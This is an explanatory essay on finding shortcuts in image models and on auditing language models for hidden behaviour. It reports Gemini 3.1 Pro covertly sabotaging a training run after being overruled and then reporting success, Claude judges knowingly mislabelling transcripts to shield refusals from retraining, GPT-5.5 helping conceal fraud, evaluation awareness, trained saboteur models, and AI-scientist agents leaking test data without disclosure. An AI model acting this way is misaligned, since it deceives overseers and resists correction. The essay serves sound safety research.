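The analysis sorted the horse photographs into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The analysis also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this. Changing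 how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

The method groups maps by where the influence falls, so it is well suited to finding a tag that always sits in a corner. It would probably do worse with a cue that moves around or covers the whole image. A person also has to decide which groups are a problem. For example, hurdles are a sensible clue that a showjumping photograph contains a horse, but a model that depends on them may miss a horse in a field.

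### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many foundation models learn from images without task-specific labels, and a shortcut in one can affect every task researchers adapt it for. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts with a version of LRP that shows which parts of two images make the model treat them as similar.

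In a test on chest X-rays from two sources, PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, treated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate (averaged over positive and negative cases). It made no mistakes on X-rays from the larger source, but it wrongly classified 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from the smaller source as positive. The test set contained only 25 COVID-negative X-rays from that source, so the exact rate is uncertain.

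Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three general image models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on telling apart kinds of truck and kinds of fish. The maps suggested that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage-truck photographs, while the other two relied on the truck. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. To check, the researchers added the logo to every truck photograph. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the kinds of fish.

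| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

For the trucks, the maps correctly predicted which model would lose accuracy. When the researchers removed CLIP's internal features that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. The fish results are less clear because CLIP lost only slightly more accuracy than the model trained with labels.

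Their most surprising case is a simple model that finds faulty products by comparing photographs with those of good ones. The maps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of faulty products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image before it reached the model restored the lost performance, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

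The paper claims to be the first to show these effects in models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in models that detect unusual images. Every model in the 2020 study was sometimes right for the wrong reason.

### The COVID-19 X-ray detectors

In 2020 several groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used saliency maps and tests at other hospitals to investigate whether such systems relied on shortcuts. They noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as cropping or labelling, predicted the diagnosis.

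DeGrave and colleagues trained a neural network on 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The network did well on new X-rays from the same collections, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained a second network on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. It also did well on new X-rays from its own collection but badly on those from the first dataset.

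The researchers considered two less troubling explanations for the gap. They tried simpler models, because large networks may be especially prone to shortcuts. They also counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, because some who tested positive may have had nothing visible on their X-rays. Neither change closed the gap.

To find the cause, they made maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, here COVID-negative X-rays. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the body is which), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also trained another network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. This network changed the lungs much as a radiologist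 would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested two of the suspected shortcuts. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. For comparison, they made the same kind of change with 1,000 random patches of equal size.

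| Change to the X-ray | Model's odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | Fell about 280-fold | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | Rose about a million-fold | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | Rose about 700-fold | 4 of 1,000 |

Each row describes a single X-ray, and even a million-fold rise in the odds may not change the diagnosis if they start low enough. But the comparison with random patches makes it very unlikely that the network was reacting only to the editing itself.

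The drop in performance on the Spanish X-rays showed that something was wrong, but not what. The maps suggested causes, and the edits confirmed two of them. The shoulder result also showed that testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. Positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both datasets, so a model that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. That follows if shortcuts caused the whole drop and positioning accounted for at least some of the half that remained, but they did not measure how much positioning contributed.

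### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look sensible, for example by tracing the outline of a bird in a photograph, without reflecting what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for this problem. One replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The other shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new model until it has memorised them. A map that reflects what the model learned should change substantially in both cases.

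Plain gradient maps passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values, failed because it produced nearly the same map even after the researchers had randomised the whole network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that uses no AI model. A scientist using guided backpropagation could therefore get a detailed map from a model that had learned nothing.

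After randomisation, the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients no longer matched the original ones, but the shape of the bird was still visible. This is because the method multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the model computes, so the outline of a white digit on a black background always remains visible. One version of LRP has the same property in some common networks. The horse result doesn't depend on LRP being reliable, though, because cutting out the tag changed the model's output.

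A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the outcome of the randomisation check depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the check on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In a photograph of a single bird, a method may have little else to highlight, so an unchanged map is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Failing the original check therefore doesn't settle whether a method is unreliable, and passing it doesn't prove much either, because a map can depend on the model and still credit the wrong features.

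A map can also highlight the right place when the model is relying on the wrong feature there. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux whose maps highlighted areas that radiologists considered important. Experiments still found bias from the databases. A network that responds to image sharpness inside the lungs could produce much the same map as one that responds to infection.

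### Shortcuts nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to distrust their data when they made their maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. They then confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut by adding it to images from other classes and checking that the model assigned more than 85% of them to the class where it had been planted. A model counted as clean if this figure was below 10% for every shortcut.

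The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an output. When the tester knew about the shortcut and it was visible, the attribution maps and the concept method could detect it. Both did less well with the blur. The attribution maps could also falsely suggest that a clean model relied on the tag.

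To imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, the researchers compared explanations from shortcut models and clean models on images without the cue. None of the methods conclusively distinguished the two kinds of model. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation effectively revealed that a model relied on one. Among those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only with visible shortcuts.

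The comparison on images without the cue is a harsh test, because in practice the cue is usually somewhere in the data. The source tag, for example, was in a fifth of the horse photographs, so someone who makes maps for the whole dataset has a chance of seeing it. Spectral relevance analysis found the aeroplane borders, which nobody had suspected. People looking at the same network's maps by hand had missed them, which fits the result with the 200 participants. Maps seem more likely to reveal an unknown shortcut when software sorts many of them than when a person looks at a few.

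*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative finding and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A scientist usually has only one model and no version without the shortcut to compare it with, so they might still miss a difference that such a comparison would show.

For cues like blur, which have no particular location, it may be better to test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detective" models, each checking for one kind of shortcut. If a detective can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones by their sharpness, a diagnostic model could learn to do the same. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had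 curated.

### Why changing the cue is stronger evidence

Different attribution methods can give different maps for the same model, and usually nobody knows what the correct map would be. The result of changing a suspected cue is much easier to interpret. If adding a tag to a photo of a Ferrari makes the model classify it as a horse, the model is responding to the tag, whatever the maps show. The tester can also compare this effect with the effect of an irrelevant change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

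Erasing one cue from an image can still miss a shortcut. For example, a model might label a photograph as cancer if it contains either a ruler or an ink mark. If a photograph contains both, erasing only one doesn't change the label, so the test reveals the shortcut only when both are erased. Saliency maps can help by suggesting which cues to remove together.

Changing one image also doesn't show how much of the model's score depends on the cue. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so the tag can't explain the model's success on the rest. To measure this, a researcher has to remove the cue from the whole test set, or add it to every image, and recalculate the accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with the logo and found that it accounted for 4.5 points of CLIP's accuracy on trucks.

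### Does science need transparent models?

Philosophers of science disagree about what a scientist may conclude from a model without knowing how it works, even when it predicts accurately at every hospital and no intervention reveals a shortcut.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that a model's demonstrated reliability can justify using it and believing its results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to expect it to work.

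This is a strong argument for using a model's predictions, but much depends on what counts as showing that the model is reliable. The COVID-19 detectors were reliable on new X-rays from the same collections. Durán and Formanek could fairly answer that nobody had shown the detectors to be reliable elsewhere. But nobody can test every future condition, so someone has to judge which untested conditions are similar enough to the tested ones. That judgment is easier if they know what the model responds to. A model that relies on how patients are positioned may be accurate for years and then fail when a hospital changes its procedure.

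Emily Sullivan argues that understanding a phenomenon through a model depends on independent evidence linking the two, not on transparency itself. Two models could be equally opaque and equally accurate, one predicting skin cancer from photographs of moles and the other predicting honesty from photographs of faces. Dermatologists have independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence about faces and honesty, and reading every parameter of the face model would not provide it.

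Sullivan seems right that transparency isn't enough. Scientists would learn nothing about cancer from a skin-cancer model that detects rulers, even if they could read its rule. But the same example suggests that some transparency is necessary. Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the model only if it responds to moles, so someone has to find out what it responds to before they can tell which evidence is relevant. A few well-chosen interventions may be enough for that.

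Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that scientists can't conclude that a phenomenon depends on a feature just because a faithful explanation shows that a reliable model relies on it, however good the model and the explanation are. Scientists commonly make this inference. But reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

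They support this with three cases:

- **A shortcut that fails elsewhere.** The X-ray markers are an example. The maps correctly showed that the model used them, but it took knowledge of radiology to recognise them as irrelevant.
- **A shortcut that works wherever anyone can test it.** Suppose sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease will then make identical predictions, so collecting more patients can't tell them apart. Researchers would have to edit an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.
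- **No shortcut at all.** A model could agree with the phenomenon on every possible input and still work differently inside, just as two computer programs can sort a list by different steps.

The argument is convincing for claims about inner mechanisms. The model of planetary orbits described earlier, for example, made accurate predictions without relying on the law of gravity. The argument is less convincing for claims about what would happen if something changed, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model correctly predicted how a cell responds to switching off any combination of genes, a faithful account of how its predictions depend on those genes would also be true of the cell, although it would not reveal which molecules carry the effects. Oh and Jin could reply that this works only because biologists already know that the inputs represent real changes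 to the cell, which is the kind of outside evidence Oh and Jin say is needed. Also, no existing model is nearly that accurate.

Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses when other evidence makes them plausible. Testing such a hypothesis requires experiments on both the model and the phenomenon. For example, if removing a gene from the model's input changes its prediction, the model relies on that gene. To find out whether the cell also relies on it, a biologist has to switch the gene off in living cells.

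## Can audits of language models find hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss?

An X-ray model takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a researcher can list most of the cues worth testing. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list every possible input, and its behaviour can depend on a rare trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it.

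Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation during 12 of 20 runs of one scenario. They also report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in another scenario.

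Auditors look for hidden behaviour without a fixed list of questions. They can put the model in invented situations and watch what it does, or examine its internal calculations.

### Audits run by other models

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses two models to test a third, the target. An auditor model turns a researcher's short instruction into a full scenario, plays the users and colleagues, and invents the files and messages that the target can open. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

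Lynch and colleagues used it to search for serious failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the research agent for a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team is about to train a model in a way that removes its internal representations of introspection. Records in the scenario show that Gemini has objected and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced the file that controls the removal with one full of zeros, so the training finished normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported success without mentioning the swap. It admitted the change only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

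Gemini secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another eight. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Many interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team.

Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to measure its rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's covert rate is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The researchers also revised the scenario while trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in versions the researchers didn't write. For both reasons, they warn against using the results to rank models.

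The same model can behave in opposite ways in the same scenario. In one scenario, a fictional founder who is closing his company asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it sent the notice and later used the founder's laptop to warn them not to rely on it. Someone who ran the scenario only once could have concluded that GPT-5.5 helps with fraud, refuses to help, or reports it.

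The target may also detect that a scenario is invented. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Anthropic compared audit transcripts with real ones. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised its "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. If this means choosing the more realistic of two transcripts, a perfect imitation would score 50%. The target's rate of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) did not change significantly. So the less realistic audits don't seem to have missed much reward hacking, though this is weak evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test.

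### When the judge changes the label

An automated audit also depends on its judge. Lynch and colleagues noticed that a Claude judge had mislabelled some transcripts, so they ran an experiment to find out why. They chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. Judges had to say whether the model had complied with its operator, and the right label was always "non-compliant".

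When the prompt told the judge that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said that developers would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. In some of their written reasoning, the judges noted that the model had refused but still chose the wrong label to protect the refusal.

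A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Petri's auditor had the same problem when the researchers asked it to label the transcripts it had produced. With Opus 4.6 as the auditor, all ten labels were wrong when the correct label would have discouraged refusals, and none were wrong when the consequence was reversed.

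GPT-5.5, which scored the sabotage and fraud runs, mislabelled 11.1% of the refusals in the condition where Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6%. The researchers had picked subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge in general. An auditor could use judges from several developers, avoid telling them what the labels are for, and have a person read a sample of the transcripts.

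### Auditing models with a known flaw

To measure what an audit misses, researchers need a model with a known flaw, so they deliberately train one. They call it a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The team ran Petri on these three models and two harmless ones, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

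Bowman classified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but this didn't show in the averages. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts each score ten points higher, the average rises by less than 0.1. Bowman caught the other two models by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

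The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs. A reviewer who has audited many harmless models in a row might read fewer transcripts and trust the summary, much as people stop checking other systems that usually work.

### Sparse autoencoders

Internal methods might reveal behaviour that never appears in a transcript, because they examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Unlike attribution maps, these methods are designed to identify what the activations represent.

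A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks each activation into parts that people may be able to recognise. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer list, f, and ReLU replaces any negative values with zero. The decoder uses f to rebuild the activation as closely as it can, giving x̂. The SAE learns the weights W and the offsets b by minimising a loss:

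loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many entries of f at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. (Researchers keep the directions at a fixed length, or the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

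Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If most of those texts are about AI laws, they might call the feature "AI regulation". The name is a guess, because the training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction whether or not the features match human ideas.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train it in four steps:

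1. Run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. At each placeholder, add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.
4. Adjust the oracle until its answers match the known ones.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about the target's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. The researchers then tested it on versions of the target with secrets that were not in its training data. Some of these versions gave hints about a secret word but did not reveal it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%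 for the best earlier internal method.

An oracle might do well by reconstructing the text the target model was reading and answering from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate. One of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments largely avoids this problem. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. On three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training. Some of the information must have come from the activations, since the text contained only a name. But the models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

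An oracle is also an opaque AI system, and it often guesses wrong. The researchers did not train it to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. An auditor can therefore over-rely on it, just as a doctor can over-rely on a chatbot.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a hidden objective with methods like these. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. If such a model predicts that reward models will give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it adds chocolate to every recipe.

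Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective by training it on invented documents about the biases of reward models. They then trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

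SAE features helped teams find the objective, and the result is often cited as a success for internal methods. But the winning teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit. The game shows that greater access helps, but not how much of the help came from looking inside the model. Four teams are also too few to measure a success rate, and the same teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

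### Which tools help an auditor?

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Each went into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in all. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every version not to disclose its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

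The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the target's continuations of many partial texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the target's guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies that begin with words chosen for the target | 51.6% |
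| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a version of the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work from outside the target model, using another model to write varied openings for the target to continue. When the auditing agent had to write the openings itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

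Internal tools helped with some models. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made little difference overall, but they helped expose one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, where it picked up the subject from the features and then asked the model about it. It found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two outside tools.

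Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent asked fewer questions of its own and followed leads from the transcripts instead. This looks like over-reliance by an AI agent on another AI tool.

The rates probably make auditing look easier than it is. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. AuditBench also has no harmless models, so it can't measure false alarms. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools.

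### How the flaw got there

The most successful tool in AuditBench did especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time. This may be because asking a model to continue a text brings out something like the documents it trained on. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. So a tool's score depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw.

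AuditBench can't show whether some models were harder to audit because their flaw was better hidden or because they displayed it less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for frequency in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 copies by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the outputs of one with the quirk. The table shows how often an activation oracle led an investigator to the quirk.

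| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Changes to the original preference training only | 10.8% |
| Copied from a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

(In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The 10.8% is for one of the seven direct methods, in which the researchers altered the data from this stage of the model's development instead of adding more training afterwards.)

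Changing the original data usually produced models whose quirks were among the hardest to find. This method is also closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied with the quirk, the base model and the tool. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

They also tested mixing unrelated examples into the training data, a common way to make model organisms more realistic. Karvonen and colleagues had done this to keep their models' secrets from being too easy to read. In eight comparisons, the oracle did worse with mixing in two, better in two, and about the same in four. Adding unrelated examples therefore doesn't reliably make a test harder.

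The models had only about a billion parameters, and a fixation on submarines is much simpler than deliberate deception, so the exact figures may not apply to large models. The most successful methods also compared a model's activations with those of its original version. The developer of a commercial model may have earlier versions for comparison, but they will differ from it in many ways besides any flaw.

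### When is an interpretation good enough?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The difference was greatest on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority in its research. The result is good evidence against using SAEs to detect a known problem, but weaker evidence about unknown problems, because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to find.

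Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards for claims about what happens inside a model. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under slightly different conditions. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate how the model will behave in situations they have not yet tested.

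One example is a neuron that affects whether a translation into Spanish uses the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man, researchers can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, would show which it responds to.

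Their ratings of four families of methods are:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(A concept bottleneck makes a model base its answer on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Attention methods look at which words a model gives most weight to.)

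No method meets all three standards. The low rating for SAEs has some experimental support. In one study the paper cites, a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. But the ratings come from a position paper and are its authors' judgements rather than the results of a common test. They also don't cover activation oracles.

The standards are right for someone who wants to repair a model or claim that it has no hidden objective. An auditor who is only looking for leads can accept lower standards. The SAE feature for AI regulation did not have to be reproducible to be useful, because the agent checked it by questioning the model. But a method that produces many false leads wastes time, as the honesty steering did.

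### Flaws that nobody planted

An auditor who finds a planted flaw has shown that the method works on one flaw, planted in one way. Flaws that arise by accident could be harder to find, because they may leave fainter traces than a short burst of extra training on a single behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest this. But they could also be easier to find, because the models in AuditBench were trained not to disclose their flaws, and a model with an accidental flaw may not conceal it at all.

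The uncertainty affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of such flaws, like the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average across tools for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance is still about 8%.

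Auditors learn more when a method misses a planted flaw than when it finds one, because after a miss they have no good reason to trust the method to find similar flaws that they don't know about.

Behavioural audits have already found flaws that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody planted, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaging experiments and Claude models mislabelling transcripts. Nobody knows how many other flaws the same audits missed. Developers could estimate this better by using several training methods to plant flaws in copies of their own models, and mixing in harmless copies. Testing auditors who don't know which copies are which would then give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each method.

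## What goes wrong unseen when AI agents carry out the research?

An audit can find faults in a language model. But when an AI agent carries out a study, the finished paper shows only some of the many small choices the agent made, such as which cases to leave out and which results to report.

Social scientists have begun to hand research tasks over to AI agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February–March 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. While 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists but 6% or less in public health, education and communication research. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors.

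These figures are probably too high for the whole profession, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered them access to its paid product. Over the previous six months, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Agent users may have been more productive to begin with. If agents did cause the difference, no journal has reviewed most of the extra papers.

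### Four tests with known answers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looks for hidden faults in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write a paper. The researchers tested for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing them.

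The task was invented so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

For the benchmark test, the researchers gave each system a shuffled list of 20 randomly named datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. Each name came with a supposed best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, but in 82.4% of its selections it took the first four datasets on the list. A reader of either system's paper would see which four datasets the system used but not how it had picked them.

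For the leakage test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Nobody can predict a random flip, so a valid score can't be much above 80% or 70%. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had used only part of the data or generated new data, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. One of those two runs scored 66%, which is below the limit, so nobody could have spotted the problem from the score alone.

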